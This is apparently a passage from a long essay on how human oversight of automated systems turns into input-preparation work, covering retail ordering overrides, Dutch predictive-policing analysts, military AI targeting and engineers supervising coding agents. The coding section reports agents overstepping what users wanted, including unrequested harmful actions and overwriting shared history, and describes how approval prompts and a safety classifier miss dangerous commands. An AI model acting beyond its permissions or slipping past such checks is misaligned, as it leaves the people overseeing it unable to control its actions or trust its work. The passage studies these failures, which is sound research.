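Later versions of ORION, UPS's routing software, remove some of the reasons drivers had for leaving the planned sequence of stops. UPS says that the software now recalculates routes during the day as traffic and orders change, and it covers more than 66,000 routes. Drivers may have less need to work around traffic jams, but they also have less time to learn a sequence before it changes.

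### Whether overrides make money

Some evidence supports companies that discourage overrides, since shop managers often change automated orders for reasons of their own. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets and found that managers consistently changed the system's advice. They may think the system is wrong, or their incentives may differ from its objective of minimising cost. A manager who has to find staff to fill the shelves on a Saturday may want the delivery on Thursday, even if Saturday is cheaper for the chain. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, likewise found that managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing.

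In a 2020 field experiment at a car parts retailer, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested how profit changed when the merchants who choose the company's stock could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. The reason may be that a new part has little sales history, while a merchant may have heard about it from the supplier. In a 2021 summary of the experiment, George Mason University suggests that buyers could choose which products to stock and leave the algorithm to distribute them among the stores.

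In a later experiment, merchants could change the inputs instead. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a spare parts chain whose inventory algorithm used a sales forecast. Letting merchants adjust that forecast raised profitability by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with leaving everything to the software. The experiment covered 17,476 products from 96 suppliers.

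These results suggest that working on inputs is not always a poor substitute for checking outputs. A merchant who raises a forecast because a supplier has told her about a recall is using independent information. The algorithm then turns her estimate into stock levels, probably more consistently than she would. She has some control over the result, unlike an Amazon manager who corrects the spelling of a colour. But she might not notice if the algorithm sent the parts to the wrong stores, because she can change a forecast without looking at where they go.

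The two percentages measure different things, so we can't add them together to conclude that changing inputs is better than overriding outputs. The later experiment involved only 24 merchants, and a different group might have done worse. Kesavan and colleagues found that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily bring more profit, so a merchant could improve her forecasts without improving the orders. She needs to see what happens to the stock to know whether her changes help.

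Profit or sales may also be the wrong measure of a good override. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports on managers who decided what to stock in two kinds of shop. When they overrode the software for shops the company owned, they chose to stock less 7 per cent of the time. For independent shops, where they took the owners' preferences into account, the figure was 37 per cent. The smaller orders were worse decisions in the sense that the products would probably have sold, but an owner who has to pay for unsold stock may reasonably prefer to order less.

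An average can also hide the value of a rare correction. If a correct override gains *g* and a wrong one loses *l*, overriding pays on average when the share of correct ones is above *l* / (*g* + *l*). Suppose ordering extra stock before an advertising campaign gains $5,000 and a needless change loses $100. Overriding then pays if more than one in 51 overrides is correct. A trial during a season with no campaigns would record only the $100 losses, and a company that abolished overrides because of it would miss the $5,000 gain at the next campaign.

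## Analysts who stand between a model and a decision

In 2013 the Dutch police introduced a program that predicts where and when crimes are likely to happen. Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman (2018), in *Hotspots and blind spots*, report that the program's lead developer doubted police officers would study the output, because he saw them as "very eager to act and not very eager to think". The police therefore gave the output to office staff, who had to turn it into advice. Patrol officers typed up the incident reports that filled the police databases.

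In this arrangement, which we can call *two-way translation*, one group turns events into data, another turns a model's predictions into advice, and the person who acts on the advice sees neither group at work. A warehouse manager who relays a score can at least see the score, but a Dutch police manager received only a single slide that gave a recommendation without its source.

### What patrol officers put into the database

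Waardenburg's doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), describes eight months with an emergency response department in a large Dutch city. She joined 109 shifts, usually in the back seat of a patrol car, and noted every fifteen minutes what the officers were doing. She also recorded twelve long conversations with officers and compared their written reports with her own notes.

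In an average nine-hour shift, officers spent 2.5 hours responding to incidents and 3 hours reporting them. They filled in fixed fields and chose labels from menus, much as officials do in a screen-level bureaucracy. They could not skip this work, because the software attached their call sign to every incident the control centre sent them to, and their chiefs could see which reports were missing.

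Some of the work resembled the dispatcher's repairs to addresses. An officer called Jan found a man asleep on a station platform, in an area the man was not allowed to enter, but Jan could not select "trespassing" in the software. He tried different settings for fifteen minutes. Then a senior colleague suggested changing the location from the platform to the waiting area. Jan could then select the label, but the database recorded the wrong location.

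Officers also changed what they did on the street because of the report they would later have to write. One described "writing your report in your head" before reaching the scene. Waardenburg identifies three coping strategies: avoiding work, deviating from protocol and capturing experiences.

Officers avoided work by setting their radios to "unavailable" while they drove around with nothing to do. If the control centre asked for someone to take a bicycle theft at the end of a night shift, nobody answered, because it meant hours of typing. On one patrol, every crew was "unavailable" when a call came in about several men pushing a screaming girl into a car. After the control centre described the scene, at least five crews offered to go, and two officers who were already in the area could not get through to the control centre. By the time it noticed them, they had driven past the spot without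 knowing where to look.

Officers deviated from protocol mainly because someone they arrest for shoplifting becomes a "shoplifter" in the database, perhaps for years. If a first offender had taken something cheap, such as an energy drink and a chocolate bar, they tried to persuade the shop to settle for a fine and a ban, which kept the incident out of the database. They usually did this out of a sense of fairness, but two officers let a boy go because reporting him would "cause too much hassle", which left the same gap in the data.

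Officers could choose to wear body cameras, and they used them to record their experiences because they could not know who would later read a report. An officer called Jack was wearing one when he shot a man who was threatening him with a kitchen knife. The footage showed that the man had not been moving towards him, which nobody at the scene had noticed. According to Waardenburg, the case went to court only because of this detail, but the footage also convinced the court that Jack had acted in self-defence.

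*The Hidden Cost of Data Production* (2024), a later paper on the Dutch police, argues that digital reporting takes away discretion that officers need on the street. Officers regain some of it through coping strategies such as hiding from the control centre, but these strategies conflict with professional values like helping people.

An auditor who compared the reports with the incidents they describe would miss most of this. Nobody wrote a report on the shoplifter, for example. Waardenburg's observations show that officers behaved this way, but not how much it changed the predictions. The effect may have been small, since the program was built mainly on burglaries, car thefts and robberies, which victims usually report. The patrol officers, like the warehouse workers with their scanners, had not drifted.

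### How the program made its map

The Crime Anticipation System (CAS) divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and each day into four-hour blocks. Its developers collected 47 variables for each square, such as the average house price and the time since the last burglary. They left out data about particular individuals to prevent profiling. They used logistic regression, the same kind of formula the European bank used to turn its scores into a probability of default. Each variable *x*ⱼ had a weight *β*ⱼ that the program learned from three years of records, and the program added up the terms *β*ⱼ*x*ⱼ to score the square. The office staff saw only a map, on which squares with a higher probability were darker.

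### Messenger, interpreter and curator

The people who received the map had previously been "information officers", who looked things up in police databases when somebody asked. The work had low status, and one of them described the department as a shelter for officers "with back problems or illnesses". The police now called them *intelligence officers* and asked them to explain the predictions. Waardenburg followed them for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. In the published version of this study, *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (2022), Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva name the three roles the officers went through: messenger, interpreter and curator.

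When they acted as messengers, the intelligence officers copied the predictions into a Word document. This took 168 selections from a drop-down menu each week, one for each of four crime types in every four-hour block. The officers were afraid to leave anything out, and they assumed that police managers would know what lay behind the predictions. The managers did not know and tended to ignore the long lists.

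To become interpreters, the intelligence officers had to find out why a square turned red. The developers showed them the list of variables but not which ones had mattered for a given prediction. One officer said that even "a top three" would help. The developers replied that the reasons for a prediction were hard to get from the algorithm and probably too complex for people to follow.

Waardenburg and colleagues attribute this failure to the opacity of machine learning, but that explanation is only partly convincing. Logistic regression is one of the easier methods to interpret, because each term *β*ⱼ*x*ⱼ shows how far a variable raises or lowers the score. The developers could have displayed the three largest terms for each square. These would not have revealed what caused the burglaries, but they would have shown whether a prediction depended more on recent crimes or on house prices. An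 intelligence officer called Fred wanted to know this because he would send a patrol to an area with many recent burglaries, but would warn residents of a wealthy area to improve their locks. The developers worked in another building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year, which may explain the failure better than the opacity of the method does.

Reading police reports helped the intelligence officers explain why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning. A family who leave home at 8:00 and find a broken window at 18:00 can only report that the burglary happened between those times, and the officers concluded that CAS counted it as happening at 8:00. If the burglar was equally likely to come at any time in those ten hours, there is only a 40 per cent chance that he came before 12:00, but CAS would always count the burglary as a morning one. When the officers suggested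 another method, the developers insisted that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method".

The analysts also asked patrol officers about the neighbourhoods on the map and asked managers what they wanted. The managers wanted as little information as possible. The analysts cut the list from an average of 28 time blocks to five, and from 56 locations to two. They dropped burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before, and added details about locks, student housing or possible suspects.

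This was a rough output check, since one quiet week is a weak reason to reject a prediction based on three years of data. Some choices had nothing to do with accuracy. In November 2017, two intelligence officers chose two new hotspots over two familiar ones so that patrol officers would not get bored.

The managers liked the shorter advice and gave the intelligence officers about twenty minutes at the start of their meetings. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47 per cent in a year, and the station won a national award. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, although the intelligence officers had been discarding most of its predictions. Waardenburg notes that the fall could also have had other causes, such as criminals moving from burglary to cybercrime.

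As curators, the intelligence officers largely set CAS aside. "We don't refer to CAS anymore," said one of them, Wendy. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool for sorting and labelling police reports. The tool spread each burglary over the hours when it could have happened. It made no predictions, but the officers could see how it arrived at its figures. They first decided for themselves where the problem was, then checked whether the output from CAS matched.

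Only the intelligence officers knew about this change. Their head of department told them to "keep these choices away from police management". The managers checked their phones during explanations and usually followed the advice. The developers still believed that the intelligence officers were making CAS's predictions useful to the police.

### More influence without better oversight

The dispatcher at the depot lost influence as she spent more time on inputs, but the intelligence officers gained it. They started by looking up crime numbers on request and ended by telling managers where to send their officers. They also showed little automation bias, since they noticed odd predictions and responded to them. People who start as translators can therefore gain power over a decision if they have their own information and a manager who listens.

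Even so, they were not overseeing CAS well, because as curators they reached their own conclusion first and used CAS mainly to confirm it. Agreement between their conclusion and CAS was weak evidence, because both relied on police records. If the residents of a street had stopped reporting burglaries, CAS and the Excel tool would both have shown little burglary there.

The curators' judgment may have been better than the program's, but to find out, somebody would have had to compare both with the crimes that followed. The managers could not ask for this comparison because they did not know the source of the advice had changed. The developers had no reason to correct the burglary times if they thought everyone was using them. The Polish ministry was in a similar position when its counsellors changed answers without overriding the result.

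Patrol officers came to trust the algorithm more. Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman describe a briefing in June 2018 at which CAS had predicted a high level of nuisance. An intelligence officer had searched the police databases for a suspect and added him to the briefing slide by hand. Several officers objected that the man was a much more serious criminal and that watching him for nuisance was ridiculous. The commander answered that there would "surely be a reasonable link" because the information came from the intelligence department. The discussion ended there.

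CAS could not have chosen this man, because its developers had left individuals out. But the slide combined a prediction with a colleague's guess, and the officers in the room had no way to tell them apart. One patrol officer was so impressed by the number of variables that he said "that machine must really be a monster!" Another thought neighbourhood officers were too subjective and preferred to follow the data, but he was often following a different colleague's judgment.

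*The Digital Leviathan*, a thesis on the police data system POL-INTEL, argues more broadly that treating such systems as black boxes lets the police hide their own biases and practices. The Dutch intelligence officers had a less sinister motive, since their managers had asked for short advice, but the effect was similar.

*Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the program's public entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, states that the police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025 after an evaluation. Under "human intervention", the entry states that staff combined CAS results with other police information to make a recommendation. This could describe either an interpreter who corrects the predictions or a curator who barely looks at them.

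### Checking military targets

Military analysts also stand between a system and a decision, but armed forces keep most evidence about the analysts' work secret. Project Maven is a Pentagon program that uses computer vision to find people and vehicles in images and video. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human watchers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

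The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but that does not show whether the people inside were fighters. Most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound at the time, so there was probably little other information about where the vehicle had come from.

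In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

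A more recent case is the US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 180, and most of the dead were children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. According to a legal analysis by Just Security, satellite images show that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016 and given playgrounds and bright paint.

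Officials have said little publicly about the US strike on an Iranian school. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a news summary, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike. Lawmakers asked whether a human had verified this target, and Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

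Most of what we know about the checking comes from unnamed people. Analysts are supposed to verify old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency with newer images or data from another agency, according to The New York Times (2026). WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* quotes one person familiar with the preliminary findings as saying that Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. A source told The Washington Post (2026) that there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

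Three people told CNN that the targeting software contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that the military ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If their account is right, the software prompted users to make the check that was needed.

The sources disagree about whether AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Former military leaders told Semafor that the base was probably on a list of fixed targets compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. They also said that reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School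 That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg report based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Those officials named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with old satellite images and staff cuts.

Central Command and the Pentagon declined to comment to The New York Times, though the Pentagon said the incident was under investigation. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not respond to a request for comment, according to WRTV. It has therefore not been established whether a machine generated this target or how long anyone spent checking it. But a recent satellite image would have shown the playgrounds, regardless of who or what put the school on the list.

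In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Cooper's statement that humans approved the strike does not resolve this concern, because a person can approve a target after looking only at the target list.

### What decides whether an analyst checks or relays

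An analyst needs sources that the model has not already summarised. A dark square on a map shows only the model's conclusion, so the analyst needs the burglary report to see that nobody knows when the burglar came. The sources also have to be recent. An analyst who opened a ten-year-old image of the Minab base would have been checking one outdated record against another.

The time available limits how thoroughly analysts can check each target. At 20 seconds each, one person can approve a thousand targets in under six hours. At half an hour each, the same thousand would take 500 hours, or a full working day for 63 people. A commander who gives five analysts until the evening to approve all thousand is choosing to have most of them checked only briefly.

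The Dutch intelligence officers had the police reports and time to read them, but their managers could not tell from the slides which advice came from CAS and which from the officers. Advice copied straight from CAS would have looked the same as advice that ignored it. A more informative slide might have read: "CAS predicts burglaries here on Monday afternoon. We removed this because we arrested the main suspect on Friday." A manager could then have asked whether the suspect worked alone, and the developers could have counted how often the officers disagreed with CAS and who turned out to be right.

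## Engineers who instruct AI agents and approve their actions

A software engineer who works with a coding agent can see much more than a Dutch police manager, who could not see how a prediction had turned into advice. A *coding agent* is an AI agent that reads a program's files, edits them and runs commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. The engineer writes the agent's instructions, can watch each step, and gets a list of every line the agent changed. She often has a formal duty to check the work, because software teams commonly require someone to review a change before adding it to the main program.

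The engineer translates by specifying, which means writing down a goal, its limits and the signs of success in enough detail for an agent to act on. Like the programmer who specified a sorting program, she is an overseer if she can check the result and a translator if she cannot.

### From a request to finished code

Suppose the furniture company wants to let customers change their delivery window on its website until noon on the day before delivery. The engineer doesn't know that the depot plans Monday's routes on Friday evening. A customer who changes a Monday delivery on Saturday will get a confirmation, but the van will still come at the old time.

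| Step | What happens | What the engineer can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She writes down the goal, the limits and the conditions for success | Whether "the day before" works for Monday deliveries |
| Standing instructions | The agent reads a file of project rules that apply to every task | Whether the rules are still true |
| Plan | The agent proposes an approach, which she revises or approves | Whether the approach fits the depot's routine |
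| Actions | The agent edits files and runs commands, sometimes after asking her | Whether a command could destroy data or send it elsewhere |
| Tests | The agent runs small programs that compare the code's behaviour with expected results | Whether the expected results are right |
| Review | She, a colleague or another agent examines the changes | Whether the website does the right thing on a Saturday |

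These six chances to catch the mistake depend on each other. If the specification is wrong about Mondays, the agent will probably carry the error into the plan, the code and the tests. The tests will then pass, because they compare the code with the specification. The engineer needs independent information, which the dispatcher could give her in one phone call.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised the work. The drawings differed from Sheridan's five-step cycle of supervision. Planning now included the first round of instructing, because an agent can act directly on a plan in ordinary language. Review and waiting had each become separate stages. While an agent worked, one developer sometimes watched YouTube, and some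 planned a job for another agent.

The way these developers learned had changed too, because they often wrote the lesson from one task into a file for the agent to read. The file helps on the next task even if the developer forgets the lesson, but it doesn't make her a better judge of the code.

### What a high approval rate means

A *permission prompt* is an agent's request for a person to approve one action before it runs. Claude Code used to show one by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, and reports that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. However, users rejected the plans Claude presented 39 per cent of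 the time.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of them. The comparison with plans also needs care, because a plan covers a whole task and contains choices about which reasonable people differ, so an attentive reader will find more to object to. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a better version, and the developers Park and colleagues studied often went through several versions before they let the agent start. Still, the 39 per cent figure shows that many users read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

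Many users also set Claude Code to skip some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules such as one allowing any Python program. The Python rule is broader than it sounds, because an agent can write a Python program that deletes a folder and then run it. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. The users in those sessions had stopped approving actions altogether, rather than approving them without looking.

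*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that the person who approves an agent's actions is usually also the user who wants the job done. Sterz and colleagues warned about this kind of role conflict, and approval prompts that interrupt the work dozens of times a day make it worse.

### One dangerous command per person

To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command (a seeded error). Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

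Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. An AI classifier that decides whether an action may go ahead blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

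| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses. The testers stopped about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5 per cent) that it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Six is a small number to draw conclusions from, but the difference suggests that both had trouble with the same commands. Adding these testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

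Anthropic makes the tool and published the results in an announcement that promoted the classifier. The testers were working on somebody else's artificial project and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so they might have read less carefully than a person whose own database was at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Because each tester saw only one planted command, the experiment also cannot show whether about one tester in seven read every prompt or every tester read about one prompt in seven. A company could fix the first problem by choosing its reviewers well, but not the second. Anthropic also does not report how it chose when to plant each command. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent may reflect differences between people rather than growing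 fatigue. Anthropic does not report how often testers stopped harmless commands.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But users chose their own settings, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

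Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

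The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. The engineer's instructions tell the agent what to do, and the classifier also compares the agent's actions with them. A vague instruction can therefore weaken both the agent's work and the classifier's check on it.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the classifier by default, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to personally review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems.

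According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the company has also argued against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because it believes they would add friction without necessarily improving safety. The experiment supports this view for long series of routine prompts, but it did not test cases where a person gets only two prompts a week, both about something important.

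If most approvals involved little checking, the engineer loses little when they disappear. She then influences the work through the specification and plan at the start, and the tests and review at the end.

### A million lines without a programmer

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that moved almost all of its effort to the start of the process. In late August 2025, the team began building an internal product with a rule that people would write none of the code. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex, which wrote it. After five months the project had about a million lines of code, and Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

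The engineers' main job became building a *harness*, the set of instructions, tools and automatic checks around an agent. When Codex failed at something, they asked what was missing from the harness and had Codex add it. They first put all their guidance into one long instruction file, but it crowded out the task, soon went out of date and was hard to check. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to separate documents on the product's design, current plans and known problems.

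They also turned some rules into programs. One set of checks controls which parts of the product may depend on which others. If Codex breaks a rule, the error message includes instructions for fixing it. In the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues studied, one developer said such automatic checks help because an agent may gradually disregard written guidance, while code "fires every time".

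At OpenAI, people may review a *pull request* (a proposed set of changes) but do not have to. Agents review most pull requests and send the work back until they find no more problems. The million lines came from about 1,500 pull requests, or roughly 670 lines each. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 new lines a day to review them all. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. Now agents search for violations of the team's written principles and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

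People still oversee this product. The engineers turn users' feedback into conditions for success and check the outcomes, and hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product. Their complaints are independent information because they do not come from Codex. They can expose a button that does nothing, but they are much less likely to expose a security hole or a design that will be hard to change in three years. Lopopolo says the team does not yet know how well the structure of such a program will hold up over the years.

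Codex also writes the documentation and the design history. An engineer who was there in the first month may remember why the team made a rule, but one who joins later and learns the product from these documents is learning it from the system she is supposed to check.

A commentary on Martin Fowler's software website, also called *Harness Engineering*, argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it. For the delivery website, that might mean asking someone at the depot to read the rules about deadlines rather than look for spelling mistakes, which the agent can find without help.

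### Time spent managing agents

Anthropic's study of how agents changed its own employees' work, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees responded with "meta-work", such as building tools to show what their agents were doing. The share of meta-work rose from 10 to 22 per cent, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) adds that the share was highest among infrastructure teams, at 29 per cent.

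This increase does not directly measure drift, because the total could double whether people were checking more or writing more instructions. Hochstein's examples of meta-work include writing specifications for groups of agents, which is input work, and giving agents performance reviews, which could be an output check. Employees also set one agent to review another's output.

The agents working for one person in engineering or research produce about 6.4 million words in one week, which would take 424 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Nobody needs to read all of it, just as the dispatcher never needed to repeat the planner's calculations. But reading even a tenth would take 42 hours, more than a normal working week.

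Agents also compete for engineers' attention. According to the Korean summary, they spent about 80 per cent of interactive session time waiting for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the figure as a share of delays, but Hochstein also says that the agents spent more time waiting than working. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. Hochstein notes that the report does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, an engineer gains very little by making decisions less carefully to avoid leaving an agent idle.

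According to the Korean summary, Anthropic found no difference in how often its engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents and by people. This is more reassuring about obvious faults than hidden ones, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing the code.

Most users probably work with fewer agents than Anthropic's staff do. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports that 84 per cent of users ran one or two at a time, and that even people who used several spent 80 per cent of their time with a single agent. Someone with one agent may still have time to read the code it writes.

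### Plans and tests as proof

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with seventeen developers about how they reviewed agents' work. The developers seldom watched an agent while it worked, and many used shortcuts to review the result.

Several developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One objected if something in the plan seemed wrong, but did not care what the agent did "in between". This saves time if the agent follows the plan. But developers in the same study said agents sometimes went off on tangents, which a plan written beforehand cannot show.

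Others relied on tests, because it is quicker to see that a test has failed than to find the fault by reading the code. One developer argued that a team could treat the code as a "complete black box" if it could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That is very hard to guarantee. On the furniture company's website, for example, the agent might write a test in which a customer changes a Monday delivery at 11:59 on Sunday. The test would pass, but the customer would still wait for a delivery that did not come.

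One developer gave two agents the same prompt and trusted their reports more when they agreed. Comparing the reports can catch an error that only one agent makes, but if the prompt is wrong, both agents may make the same mistake and still agree.

Reading the code does not always solve the problem either. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, had an agent write a feature in it, reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit". Another spent a long time trying to understand an agent's code to change something as small as a font size. If a developer asks for a correction, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so a careful reviewer has to start the review again.

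Some developers accepted this drawback. One read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code behaved.

Twelve of the seventeen developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip monitoring. Agents now do longer jobs, so developers who keep the same habits may miss more problems.

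Park and colleagues provide newer evidence from 102 Reddit threads active between May and August 2026. Developers put a lot of effort into plans so they would have less to correct later. Some listed the files an agent could change and what it must not touch. In a sample of 30 threads, the researchers marked 1,114 relevant passages, of which 366 concerned review, 204 planning and 73 monitoring. These counts measure how much developers discussed each stage, not how long they spent on it. Developers still discussed review often, but they also delegated it to other agents more than any other stage.

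Some of these developers looked at changes only after agents had reviewed them several times, because they thought people and agents caught different errors. The testers who saw planted commands caught very little that the classifier missed. But a person who knows the product and reads a finished change has much more information than a tester looking at a single command.

Companies can use the same shortcuts when they measure success. In an analysis of seven months of Claude sessions, Anthropic counted a session as successful if there was evidence that the user had achieved their aim, such as passing tests or saved work. On coding tasks, people in other occupations succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. This may mean that knowing how to program now matters less, or that code can pass tests and still have problems a good programmer would have noticed.

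### Control through goals, or writing for the agent

This evidence may mean that engineers have moved their control to the decisions they pay attention to. They reject plans far more often than commands, and a decision about the goal affects everything that follows. Less favourably, it could also mean that they write for the agent and no longer know the code well enough to judge it. The answers to the four questions about inputs differ for the two kinds of engineer.

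| Question | Engineer who controls through goals and plans | Engineer who only writes for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the objective? | She did, or she settled it with the people who need the program | Someone else did, and she lets the agent fill the gaps |
| Can she predict what a change of input does? | Roughly, because she gives small tasks and studies the results | She knows only which wording stops the errors |
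| Does she judge an input by truth or acceptance? | She asks the depot whether the rule is right | She edits the rule until the tests pass |
| Can she refuse the result? | Yes, after trying cases that she chose herself | She can reject it but has no grounds for doing so |

The more favourable reading is strongest on the first question. Developers in both studies put real effort into deciding what they wanted, and some asked an agent to question them about missing details. Even when an agent helps with the plan, the choice is still the engineer's if she understands the options and makes the decision.

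Predicting how an agent will respond to instructions is harder. Several developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* felt they had little control over how an agent worked, whatever they wrote. One found that an agent seldom recovered after a correction, so it was better to stop it and start again with a new prompt. An automatic rule that blocks changes outside one folder is more predictable than a paragraph asking the agent to be careful. The engineers at OpenAI who built such rules had more control than someone who only writes longer prompts. These engineers resemble the UPS planners, who adjusted the base route and studied how ORION's routes changed.

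A passing test can make an accepted result look like a true one. How much the test shows depends on where its expected result came from. If the dispatcher says that changes to Monday deliveries must arrive by Friday afternoon, a test of that deadline checks the code against her knowledge. But if the agent derived the deadline from the engineer's own sentence, the test shows only that the code matches that sentence.

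Almost every engineer can refuse a result, at least formally, so the last question is what grounds she has for refusing. An engineer who can't read Go can still try changing a Monday delivery on a Saturday and see whether the depot gets the message. But this test won't show her that the program stores customers' passwords unprotected. She can therefore oversee what the website does for customers while approving its security without checking it.

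The studies show where developers put their effort, but they do not establish that better planning makes up for reading less of the code. Park and colleagues leave open whether more work on plans reduces later corrections and whether review by agents improves the code. One developer they quote periodically rewrote a risky piece of code without the agent "just to keep the map in my head".

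## Whether the drift weakens oversight

People who spend their days preparing a system's inputs may get worse at overseeing it. The developer who rewrites risky code without the agent is guarding against this wider danger.

1. To oversee a system, a person needs independent information about the case, the skill to recognise a bad result, the power to change it and a motive to do so.
2. Translation work reduces all four.
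3. Nothing else in the organisation replaces what the person loses.
4. So oversight weakens, while the job title, the approval button and the signature stay the same.

The first premise closely follows the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Several people can supply the four required things between them, as long as they talk to each other. For example, a customer who has waited at home all day knows that the van did not come. She has no skill in planning and no power over the schedule, but she can still help by telling somebody who has both.

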